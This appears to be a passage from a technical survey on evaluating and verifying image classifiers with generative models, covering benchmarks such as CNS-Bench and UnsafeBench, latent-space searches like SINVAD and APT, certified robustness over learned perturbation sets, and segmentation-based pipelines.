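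The last row of the table suggests that the first four classifiers did badly mainly because the images were unfamiliar. Adding 1.3 million generated images to ResNeXt-101's training set raised its accuracy on generated test images by 33 points without reducing its accuracy on photographs. But the classifier may also have learned the generator's mistakes. If the generator always drew a construction crane when given the label for the bird, the classifier would learn to label construction cranes as birds, and the test would count this as correct.

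### Varying one condition at a time

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, first tried to make Stable Diffusion's images more like ImageNet. For each of 100 classes, they replaced the class name in the prompt with a learned vector $e$. They chose $e$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\psi(\cdot,e)\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise added to the code of an ImageNet photograph and $\epsilon_\psi$ is the generator's estimate of that noise. The vector becomes a new "word" for what the class looks like in ImageNet. This brought the FID between generated and real images down from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated images from 68% to 74%.

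The method changes only the prompt, so the six-point gain must have come from what the generator drew, not from the decoder. This confirms that the decoder alone cannot explain a drop on generated images. The size of the remaining gap depends on how well the ResNet-50 does on real photographs of the same 100 classes.

Dünkel and colleagues then changed one condition at a time, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style. For each class and condition, they trained a small set of weight changes $\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$ that makes the condition more visible. If $\theta$ is the generator's original set of weights and $s$ the chosen strength, the new weights are

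$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}.$$

CNS-Bench switches off the weight changes for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, when the overall layout forms, so the same dog can appear in nearly the same pose with no snow, light snow and heavy snow. The benchmark has 14 conditions, each at five strengths, plus the unaltered images.

Comparing generated images of dogs with and without snow restores some of the advantages of a paired test. Both sets of images come from the same decoder, so its artefacts largely cancel out and the drop in accuracy measures the effect of the snow. But as with FID*, the comparison doesn't measure the decoder's own effect on the classifier.

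To compare the generated weather effects with real weather, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, which has separate test sets of photographs taken in snow, rain and fog. The classifier's accuracy on generated weather images stayed around 95% up to an effect strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, but it remained higher than on the real weather photographs. They suggest that the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise.

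Strong settings can also destroy the object, so the benchmark needs a filter. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a set of generated images by hand and used them to test a filter that, like Bansal and Grover's, uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches a caption. It caught 90% of the images that no longer showed their class but also threw out 36% of the valid ones. The discarded images tended to be harder to classify, so the classifier's accuracy seemed to drop less than it really did. Their own filter also compares each altered image with the unaltered one, using features from CLIP and DINOv2. It caught 88% of the invalid images and discarded 12% of the valid ones. In a user study, about 1% of the images in the final benchmark did not show their class.

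Varying the strength continuously makes it possible to find each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. With snow, failures increase gradually, but with the cartoon style most occur around a strength of 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is an ImageNet class. That answer is an error under the test when the image is a cartoon of a dog, but a person might find it reasonable.

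The size of the drop also depends on how the classifier was trained. Dünkel and colleagues divided each classifier's increase in error by that of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, so lower is better. A standard vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 0.926. The same architecture scored 0.636 when pretrained on ImageNet without labels, using a method called DINO. The ranking of architectures can also depend on the strength. With the painting style, the standard transformer did better than the other architectures at low strength and worse at high strength.

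### Safety classifiers

Online platforms and image generators use safety classifiers to block violent, sexual or hateful images, many of which are now AI-generated. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on 5,060 real images from LAION-5B, a web collection, and 5,086 AI-generated images from the gallery Lexica, mostly made with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the images by hand.

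The table shows F1 scores for sexual content, which are high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe images and raises few false alarms. It also shows robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified images that a classifier still gets right after small changes to the pixels, averaged over random noise and three deliberate attacks. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are vision-language models. Q16 does not cover sexual content.

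| Classifier | F1, real | F1, generated | Robust accuracy, real | Robust accuracy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.413 | 0.355 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.507 | 0.444 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.299 | 0.290 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.507 | 0.408 |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.417 | 0.357 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.725 | 0.666 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.563 | 0.634 |

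Six of the seven classifiers, all except InstructBLIP, were less robust on generated images than on real ones. Random noise had almost no effect on accuracy for either kind of image, and the strongest attack reduced the accuracy of all five conventional classifiers to nearly zero on both. Most of the difference comes from a weaker attack called FGSM, which changes each pixel in a single step. Under FGSM, MultiHeaded kept 70.7% of its correct answers on real images but 47.4% on generated ones.

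Qu and colleagues also found that four conventional classifiers tended to be less confident on generated images than on real ones. That would help explain the lower robustness, because a smaller change is enough to move an uncertain prediction across the decision boundary. For some classifiers, however, typical confidence was similar on real and generated images.

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet may find less of the generated sexual content because they were trained only on real images and generated ones are unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity does not explain why MultiHeaded was less robust on generated images than on real ones, since it was trained only on generated images and was better at detecting sexual content in them. The generated images were also noisier and more complex by simple pixel statistics, which may make predictions less stable regardless of the classifier's training data.

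Many of the generated images that classifiers got wrong looked like paintings or were grids of several small pictures. To test whether this mattered, Qu and colleagues took 40 real unsafe images that the classifiers had recognised. From each, they made three grids and used Stable Diffusion to make six increasingly painterly versions. After they removed cases where the content had changed, 17 originals with 153 variations remained. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of these as the painted style became stronger or the grid contained more pictures. Arranging pictures in a grid requires no generator, so the drop on grids comes from layout rather than decoder artefacts.

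Labelling was again a problem. The researchers excluded images they could not label as safe or unsafe, which made up 29% of those from Lexica and 13% of those from LAION-5B. The results therefore apply only to generated images that people could label, which are probably not typical of all the images a safety classifier has to process.

### Searching for images that change the decision

Random sampling may miss rare failures. Kang, Feldt and Yoo, in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, therefore built SINVAD, which uses a VAE to search for images that change a classifier's decision. It encodes a test image $i_0$, for example a handwritten 7, and adds random noise to make many slightly different codes. It decodes each code, passes the resulting image $i$ to the classifier, and gives it the score

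$$f(i)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } N(i)=N(i_0)\\ \|E(i)-E(i_0)\| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the predicted class and $E$ the encoder. A low score is good. Images that leave the decision unchanged are useless, and among the others SINVAD prefers those with codes closest to the original's. It keeps the ten best codes, combines pairs of them, adds new noise and resets some of the numbers to their starting values. It then decodes and scores the new codes and repeats the process. The final image usually lies just across the decision boundary from the original.

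The search worked well on handwritten digits from MNIST. The classifier's highest class probability exceeded its second highest by an average of 0.996 on ordinary test digits, but by only 0.064 on SINVAD's images. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, the difference fell from 0.195 to 0.042. Such a search can show that failures exist, but ruling them out would require a formal proof covering the whole region of codes.

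Encoding and decoding an image can change the classifier's decision, so not every changed decision comes from the search. On a ten-class version of the small ImageNet pictures, a classifier was 67.4% accurate on the originals, 59.5% on copies from VDVAE (the large VAE that SINVAD used for these pictures), and 32.6% on copies from a simple VAE. A fair search would have to start from reconstructions that the classifier still labels correctly.

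Kang and colleagues then showed SINVAD's images to about 300 people for each of two datasets, MNIST and a set of handwritten letters. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much an image resembled each of two classes, such as 7 and 9. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the two ratings. The researchers compared each SINVAD image with the real image it started from and with two versions made by attacks that change pixels directly. SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters.

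Kang and colleagues count this as a success. An attack on pixels can fool a classifier while the digit still looks like an obvious 7 with some noise, whereas SINVAD had to change the digit's shape. The images still looked like digits, since the sum of the two ratings averaged 6.12, compared with 6.24 for real images. But if people can't decide between 7 and 9, it is hard to say that a classifier is wrong to answer "9", so SINVAD's images are weaker evidence of classifier errors the more they confuse people. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their VAEs do not produce labelled images. They also cite a human study by Riccio and Tonella to support the view that people broadly agree on which images are realistic, although the boundary is partly subjective.

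SINVAD is more useful for comparing pairs of classes. In 1,000 attempts per pair, it turned a 4 into an image the classifier labeled as a 9 in 940 cases, but turned a 7 into one labeled as a 6 in only 166. On the ordinary test set, the classifier mistook 7 of 982 fours for nines. The search therefore shows which classes lie close together, even when errors on real images are rare.

SINVAD can also detect faulty training data. Kang and colleagues swapped some of the labels between two digits, such as 0 and 1, and trained a new classifier for each level of mixing. For levels up to 10%, SINVAD's success rate rose steadily with the share of swapped labels, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation for errors on the test set was 0.53. Ambiguous images matter less here because they affect classifiers trained on clean and faulty labels alike.

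### Changing the generator to fool the classifier

Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, started from a real photograph but changed the generator's weights as well as the code. Their method, APT, uses StyleGAN-XL, a generator with no encoder, so its results are only indirect evidence about autoencoders. APT first searches for a code $w$ whose decoded image looks as similar as possible to the photograph. It then fixes this code and adjusts the generator's weights to minimise

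$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fool}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{real}}.$$

The first term keeps the image close to the photograph, the second pushes the classifier towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and the third uses the generator's discriminators to keep the image realistic. The process stops when the image has moved a set distance from the photograph. It removed the eye of a mantis in one case and the text on an airship in another.

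Christensen and colleagues made one set of images to fool PRIME-ResNet50 and another to fool FAN-ViT, two classifiers designed for robustness. They also tested both sets on other classifiers. The table shows accuracy on 3,000 ImageNet photographs and on their altered versions.

| Classifier | Photographs | Made to fool PRIME-ResNet50 | Made to fool FAN-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME-ResNet50 | 77.1% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
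| FAN-ViT | 83.6% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 60.9% | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt-large | 86.1% | 72.1% | 61.3% |
| MAE-ViT-H | 87.0% | 73.8% | 62.3% |
| RegNet-1280 | 83.7% | 61.3% | 53.0% |

The target classifiers lost 19.4 and 21.6 points of accuracy. Christensen and colleagues correctly conclude that the manipulations transfer to other classifiers, but the table also suggests that much of the loss had little to do with fooling a particular network. The images made to fool FAN-ViT lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt, MAE and RegNet by between 24 and 31 points, more than they lowered FAN-ViT's. Imperfect copying by the generator could lower the accuracy of all these classifiers without any attack.

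The attack's effect was partly specific to the model it targeted. PRIME-ResNet50 gave the correct class an average probability of 69.7% on photographs, 52.3% on images made to fool FAN-ViT, and 23.4% on images made to fool PRIME-ResNet50 itself. But its accuracy was only 2.4 points lower on the images made to fool it than on those made to fool FAN-ViT.

The obvious control is to run APT without the fooling term and see how often the classifier still fails. Christensen and colleagues show this for only seven pictures. One of them fooled the classifier according to the text, but six did according to the caption. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the 19-point drop came from copying.

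In a study with 40 images, 25 participants named the correct class for 95% of the photographs and 90% of the altered APT images, so changed content probably explains only a few points of the drop. An earlier method, which altered only StyleGAN-XL's latent code, left just 12.5% of its images recognisable. If researchers had counted every changed decision on those images as a classifier error, most of those errors would have come from labels that no longer matched the images.

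### When the true class changes too

The only reliable way to separate classifier errors from wrong labels is to know the true class of every image the generator can produce. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, did this with an artificial task in which a classifier decides whether a curve crosses itself. A hand-written program turns a latent code into 100 points along a curve, then computes both the correct label and a 60 × 60 image from these points. Because the program uses no trained decoder, the images have none of the artefacts that a VAE adds.

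This lets researchers measure how difficult an image is without relying on the classifier under test. Kindermans and Staats used a different classifier to guide them as they moved each code in a direction that should change the label, and they recomputed the label after moves of increasing size. The smallest move that changed the label is an upper bound on the distance from the image to the true boundary between the classes.

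A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million curves was 98.75% accurate on new ones. Most of its mistakes were on hard cases. Of the curves it got wrong, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. In many of them, the crossing was also hard for a person to see.

Next, they looked for moves in latent space that would make the classifier fail, and scored its answers against the recomputed labels. The most harmful size of move reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger moves were less harmful because they often changed the true class and made the curve easier to classify. Changing pixels directly, by amounts that were very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

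SINVAD would score many of these cases differently. If a move makes a curve cross itself and the classifier changes its answer to "crossing", SINVAD counts the changed decision as a success for the search, even though both answers are correct. If the classifier's answer stays "not crossing" after such a move, the classifier is wrong, but SINVAD rejects the image because the decision did not change.

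Searches in latent space may find real errors more often in photograph classifiers than they did in the ResNet-34, which had an almost unlimited supply of correctly labelled examples for a task with two classes. When Kindermans and Staats trained it on only about 33,000 curves, its accuracy was 89.35%, so there were many more ordinary mistakes to find. ImageNet's supply of examples is also limited, with about 1.3 million training photographs for 1,000 classes.

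Kindermans and Staats also describe an earlier study in which Stutz and colleagues (2019) searched for errors along the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly belong to the dataset. Stutz and colleagues approximated this set with a VAE trained with an adversarial loss. Because the approximation was imperfect, they repeated the experiment with a generator whose rules they knew. In the second experiment, most attacks on pixels produced images outside the set, and resistance to changes within the set seemed to rise with ordinary test accuracy.

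Such changes within the set may therefore mostly expose the same weaknesses that new test photographs would. With a VAE trained on photographs, the search can also find images that no camera would produce, and nobody can compute their true labels. As with altered copies, people would have to relabel each image that changes the classifier's decision, ideally without knowing the original class.

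## Proofs that cover every image a generative model can produce

A search like SINVAD's tries only a limited number of codes, whereas verification tools try to prove that a classifier keeps its answer for every code in a region. Take a photograph $x$ of class $y$ and a decoder $g$ that produces altered versions of it, such as the same street in different light. The property to prove is

$$\hat y(x')=y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x),$$

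where $S(x)$, the perturbation set, contains all the altered versions under consideration.

Most verification work defines this set with a simple formula, for example all images whose pixels differ from those of $x$ by at most a fixed amount. Nobody can write such a formula for snow or evening light, but a decoder can learn an approximation from examples:

$$S(x)=\{\,g(x,\ \mu(x)+\sigma(x)z) : \|z\|\le\delta\,\}.$$

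Here $z$ ranges over a ball of radius $\delta$. Two learned functions, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, shift and stretch the ball to suit each photograph.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned such sets from pairs of an image $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$. They used a conditional VAE, whose encoder takes both images and whose decoder takes the code and $x$. A third network takes only $x$ and outputs $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$, which define a separate prior for each image, whereas an ordinary VAE has a single fixed prior. Because the decoder already has the original, the code needs to describe only the change, and Wong and Kolter say that this avoids the usual blur of VAE images.

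They ask two things of a learned set. The first, which they call the necessary subset property, is that the set contains a close match for each real alteration. The distance to the best match is

$$e(x,\tilde x)=\min_{x'\in S(x)} d(x',\tilde x),$$

where $d$ can be the mean squared error. The second, sufficient likelihood, is that codes drawn at random from the prior have a good chance of producing something like the real alterations. This matters mostly when the decoder supplies training images. A proof depends on the first property, because it does not cover an alteration that the set lacks.

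Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional VAE has both properties if its training loss is low enough, although they note that real VAEs may be unable to reach the theoretical limits. The theorem also allows the set to contain images that resemble no real alteration. A successful proof covers these extra images too, but a proof can also fail because of one of them, even though that image would never occur.

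### Corruptions and lighting

For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter learned a set from 12 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression. They chose the radius by encoding held-out pairs and taking the largest distance from the centre, which was 28. Half of the corrupted test images had codes within 3.9 of the centre and three quarters within 10.2. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained in four ways. The last two columns show accuracy on the most harmful codes that a gradient search found within the given radius.

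| Training images | Clean test images | Corrupted test images | Searched, radius 3.9 | Searched, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random decoder outputs | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Harmful decoder outputs | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Both classifiers trained on decoder outputs did better on the corrupted test images than the one trained on corrupted images, so the decoder must have captured much of what the corruptions do. But the results in the last two columns are not proofs, since a better search might have found more failures.

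To get guarantees, Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the code many times, decodes each noisy code and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the most common answer has probability $p$, moving the code by less than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ cannot change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $s=3.19$ and $p=0.9$, this distance is 4.1. Because they estimated $p$ from 10,000 noisy codes, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

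The best certified accuracy was 39.4% at radius 3.9 and zero at radius 10.2. The paper reports 86.7% for the same classifier at radius 2.7, but this may be a mistake, because it equals the classifier's accuracy on clean images and would require every correct answer to be certified.

The guarantee also applies to the vote, not the classifier's answer on a single corrupted picture. Computing the vote requires the clean original, which a system usually lacks when a picture arrives already corrupted.

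Wong and Kolter also trained segmentation networks to recognise materials such as fabric or plastic in photographs of about a thousand indoor and other everyday scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. A network trained on these photographs labelled 45.2% of pixels correctly on test photographs, compared with 41.7% for one trained on decoder outputs chosen to cause errors. When a search chose the worst lighting the decoder could produce, the first network labelled 27.1% correctly and the second 35.4%. The network that was more robust to the decoder's lighting was therefore less accurate under real lighting. With smoothing, a third network had 12.4% of pixels certified at a radius that covered half of the lighting codes.

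### Checking the decoder and classifier as one network

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, looked for proofs without the element of chance. They joined the decoder to the classifier's scoring function $f$, giving a single network

$$Q(z)=f\big(g(x,\ \mu(x)+\sigma(x)z)\big).$$

The photograph $x$ is fixed, so the only input that varies is $z$, which has eight numbers in their models. The decoded pixels are now intermediate values inside the network. The verifier has to show that class $y$ keeps the highest score for every $z$ in the ball. Because $x$ does not vary, the proof does not cover how the autoencoder's output would respond to a small change in the photograph.

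Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A verifier can handle the two cases separately, and the function is a straight line in each. The decoder's last layer is harder to verify because it applies a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve with no straight pieces, to every pixel value. A handwritten digit has 784 of these values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072.

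The verifier therefore starts by replacing each curve with a band between two lines. Suppose the input to one sigmoid lies between −2 and 2. Two parallel lines through the ends of the curve can enclose it, but at an input of 0, where the true brightness is 0.5, they allow anything from 0.33 to 0.67. If the classifier keeps the same label for every image the bands allow, it also keeps that label for the true decoder's images. But a failure found this way may depend on an impossible value, such as a brightness of 0.6 at an input of 0.

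Wu and colleagues remove such false failures by adding a boundary that passes through the true value and bends there. The verifier then runs again, repeating the process until it finds a proof or a genuine failure, or runs out of time. Each bend creates more cases to check, so the method adds at most 30 boundaries in the first round and doubles the limit each round. For one pair of small networks and sheared digits, this raised the average radius the verifier could prove from 0.139 to 0.157.

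The next table shows how many of the first 100 correctly classified test images could be certified within 20 minutes each. The classifiers had ordinary training, with no preparation for these changes.

| Images and change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
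| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image without a certificate may still be safe, since the verifier could have run out of time. For shear at radius 0.5, however, the verifier certified no images and its runs averaged 136 seconds, so at least some must have ended in genuine failures rather than timeouts.

The rows can't be used to rank the changes by difficulty, because each change has its own decoder and $\sigma(x)$ rescales the ball for each image. A radius of 0.2 could mean a large rotation but a barely visible blur.

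All three radii are also small. Even if each of the eight numbers could move independently by up to 0.5, the region would contain only about 0.05% of the codes from the prior, and a ball of that radius would contain less. The region could cover a much larger share of actual shears, for example 38% if one number controlled the shear and the other seven had no effect. Wong and Kolter avoided this uncertainty by relating their radii to the codes of real pairs, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

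In another test, Wu and colleagues compared how classifiers handled sheared digits produced by a decoder. A classifier with ordinary training scored 97.9% on the original digits and 71.6% on the decoder's sheared versions. Decoder artefacts may have caused some of this drop, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on digits sheared directly by software, so their effect can't be separated from that of shearing. A classifier trained to handle shearing scored 96.5% on the decoder's versions. At radius 0.1, 86.6% of its images received a certificate, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training.

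Accuracy on decoded samples did not predict the certified rate well. Two other classifiers had similar accuracies of 78.7% and 79.5%, but certified rates of 37.0% and 73.8%. A classifier can be right on most random codes and still, for most images, fail on some code near the centre of the ball. These certificates were for "targeted" robustness, which normally means ruling out one particular wrong class, so they may be weaker than those in the table.

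### The verification benchmark

Wu and colleagues' shear test became a benchmark in an annual competition for verification tools. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe it as a generative model joined to a classifier for MNIST digits. The joined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. Their input has 792 numbers, which matches the 784 pixels of the fixed digit plus eight for the code. The ball of codes is centred on the average shear for that digit, so the images generated from it may not include the unsheared original.

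A tool gets ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The 2024 winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 1,200 over the 12 benchmarks of the main track, so it must have come first or joint first on shear, but it may not have solved every case.

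Another benchmark with a joined generator gave clearer results. The generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools had to prove or disprove that the estimate always stays close to the requested distance. Both α,β-CROWN and a tool called PyRAT settled all 21 cases, proving eight and finding counterexamples for the other 13. Some of the joined networks had tens of millions of parameters, but only five inputs varied.

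In 2022, Wu and colleagues reported that their method could not handle networks as large as popular classifiers such as ResNets. By 2024, the main track included ResNets for CIFAR-100. Those tests use small pixel changes and no decoder, so they do not show that a tool could verify a ResNet joined to a modern image decoder.

The shear benchmark was still in use in 2026, when the entrant ACT listed it among its benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a stricter check on counterexamples. Earlier rounds allowed small violations of the stated limits to make room for rounding errors, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample just outside the limits, and both answers could count as correct. The new rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly. Some borderline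 cases remain because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers.

### From decoder outputs to real images

Even a correct proof covers only the images the decoder can output. If the decoder smooths the edge of a digit, the proof applies to the smoothed version, and the classifier might classify the real digit differently. Detectors can separate photographs from their reconstructions almost perfectly, so a real image will often lie outside the set that the proof covers. The conditional decoder receives the original image as input, but it may not reproduce it exactly. In the larger of Wu and colleagues' digit decoders, for example, the digit and the code both pass through a single layer of 400 units.

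Wong and Kolter estimated this gap on held-out pairs by searching for the code whose output came closest to the real alteration. The search may miss the best code, so the result is an upper limit on $e(x,\tilde x)$ for each pair. The table lists averages over the test sets, along with the error of randomly drawn codes. Different rows may use different pixel scales.

| Change | Error of best code found | Error of random codes |
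|---|---|---|
| Digits, random pixel noise | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Digits, rotation, scaling and shifting | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 |

For the last three changes, the best code's error is between about an eighth and a fifth of a random code's. For pixel noise, it is still about four-fifths of a random code's, even though the code has 784 numbers, one for each pixel of the digit. A proof over a learned set could therefore cover changes in lighting fairly well and still miss the grain that a camera adds in poor light.

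A small average error does not settle the matter either, since a classifier may change its answer between the real image and the closest decoded one. One remedy would be to prove a stronger property,

$$\hat y(x'+u)=y \quad \text{for every } x'\in S(x) \text{ and every } \|u\|\le\eta,$$

where $u$ is an arbitrary change to the pixels and $\eta$ is at least as large as the distance to the real image. This would extend the guarantee to every real alteration within that distance of the set.

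However, the margin would have to be large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07, or about 18 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark for vision transformers in the 2024 competition, the proofs only have to cover changes of one step. The 0.005 is also an average, while a guarantee for every image would need the largest error, which no finite set of test pairs can establish for future images.

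A simpler check would be to apply the real change to the certified images and count how many the classifier then misclassifies. If it made no mistakes on 500 such images, the failure rate for similar images would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. The check would be easy for shear, because ordinary software can shear a digit exactly. Wu and colleagues report neither this count nor the approximation error of their decoders.

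For fog, the check would need photographs of the same scene with and without fog. Wu and colleagues and Wong and Kolter all used simulated fog, so even a decoder that reproduced its training images perfectly would have learned the simulation. Wu and colleagues recommend that people inspect both the learned changes and the counterexamples. If a counterexample shows a clear digit, the classifier is at fault, but if it shows a shape that no shear could produce, the decoder needs more training.

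## Images that come from segmentation networks

A classifier trained on photographs would probably do badly on a label map, so developers who want to classify such maps train a second network on them. Other systems use the map only to cut an object out of its photograph or to guide an image generator.

### Classifying the label map

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-network system for optical coherence tomography scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to image the retina in three dimensions. The segmentation network produces a map that assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes, covering anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. The classification network receives only this map and recommends one of four levels of urgency, from urgent referral to observation only.

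To train the segmentation network, people marked the tissues by hand in about 3 of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, which took about as much work as marking 21 complete scans. The trained network then segmented 14,884 scans, and the classification network learned from the resulting maps, which contained the segmentation network's usual mistakes. ConvNeXt, by contrast, had never trained on One-D-Piece copies.

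The system recommended the wrong urgency for 55 of 997 new patients, or 5.5%. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they had only the scan. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from the raw scan to the referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%, so reducing the scan to 15 classes did not measurably increase errors in this decision. The two systems may still have disagreed about individual patients, on up to about 110 of the 997 if they made their mistakes on entirely different people. The map gives each point only one class, and De Fauw and colleagues accept that other diagnoses may need details that it leaves out.

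They then tested the system on scans from other manufacturers' machines. The classification network stayed the same throughout.

| Scanner | Hand-marked training scans from that scanner | Test cases | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (original) | 877 | 997 | 5.5% |
| Spectralis | 0 | 116 | 46.6% |
| Spectralis | 152 | 116 | 3.4% |
| Cirrus | 0 | 61 | 16.4% |
| Cirrus | 6 | 61 | 9.8% |

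On Spectralis scans, the original segmentation network labelled unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina, so the classification network received a wrong map. Retraining only the segmentation network fixed this. The Spectralis scans must therefore have contained the information needed for a referral decision, and the failures came from their unfamiliar appearance. The recovery is also less likely to depend on a shortcut than recovery after ordinary fine-tuning, because the new training scans had tissue labels but no referral decisions. The retrained network therefore could not learn to associate a quirk of the Spectralis scanner with a diagnosis.

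The samples are small, however. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.4% runs from about 1% to 9%, and the improvement on Cirrus scans amounts to four cases. The 5.5% for the network without a segmentation step was measured on scans from the original scanner, so it does not show whether that design would have performed worse on a new scanner.

A wrong label map can look as clean as a correct one, with no blur or noise to reveal the error. But De Fauw and colleagues used five segmentation networks, which produced five very different maps of the same Spectralis scan before retraining. A hospital could monitor such disagreement without knowing the correct diagnosis, although it would miss any error that all five networks made.

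The direct way to measure what segmentation errors cost is to give one classifier both the network's maps and hand-drawn maps of the same scans. The hand-drawn training maps in this project covered too few slices for that. *Automated FAZ segmentation and diabetic retinopathy classification using OCTA images* describes a similar pair of networks for a simpler shape, the small area without blood vessels at the centre of the retina. Its segmentation network reached a Dice score of 97.5%. For a predicted region $P$ and a reference region $G$, this score is

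$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|}.$$

A second network used the segmented areas to separate healthy eyes from those with diabetic retinopathy, with an AUC of 100%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. When the network also had to distinguish two stages of the disease, the AUC was 82%, or 87% with a different sampling of the data and a deeper layer of blood vessels. The AUC may have been lower because the area's shape does not indicate the stage, or because small segmentation errors hid the difference. Running the same classifier on hand-drawn areas would help distinguish these explanations.

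*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) also studies how stable a map is, but without a classifier. It covers networks that segment lungs, retinal scans and street scenes. Exact verification tools cannot yet handle networks of this size, so the method draws many random alterations of an image and calculates a range that will, with high probability, contain each pixel's class scores after another random alteration. A pixel counts as robust if its original class has the highest score throughout that range. The robustness value of the map is the percentage of robust pixels.

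If every pixel keeps its class, a second network receives the same map before and after the alteration, so it gives the same answer, whatever its weights. At a robustness value of 99%, the answer could change, because the other 1% may include the small pocket of fluid on which a referral depends. A developer would then also have to prove that the second network keeps its answer for every possible labelling of those pixels. The guarantee also applies only to randomly drawn alterations, so an attacker could still find a rare one that breaks it.

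### Cutting out the object

A cut-out object loses its background and gains an artificial edge, and the mask can also contain mistakes. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the background cues from the other effects. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and cut out the objects with GrabCut, an older algorithm that doesn't use a neural network. They then put the cut-outs on a black background or on the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random one.

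The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers trained on different sets of images. The large set of photographs is about four times the size of the other training sets.

| Test images | Photographs, large set | Photographs | Cut-outs on black | Objects on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 96.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 73.2% |
| Cut-outs on black | 84.1% | 63.2% | 84.2% | 74.9% |
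| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 89.9% | 73.8% | 47.6% | 71.3% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 75.6% | 53.6% | 35.9% | 71.5% |

The classifier trained on the large set loses 6.4 points of accuracy when the object is moved to a different background from the same class. That background is still evidence for the correct class, so the loss comes mainly from rough edges, bad masks and a poor fit between the object and its new surroundings. A background from a random class lowers accuracy by another 14.3 points. This second loss is larger than the effect of having no background, because a random background can also be evidence for a wrong class.

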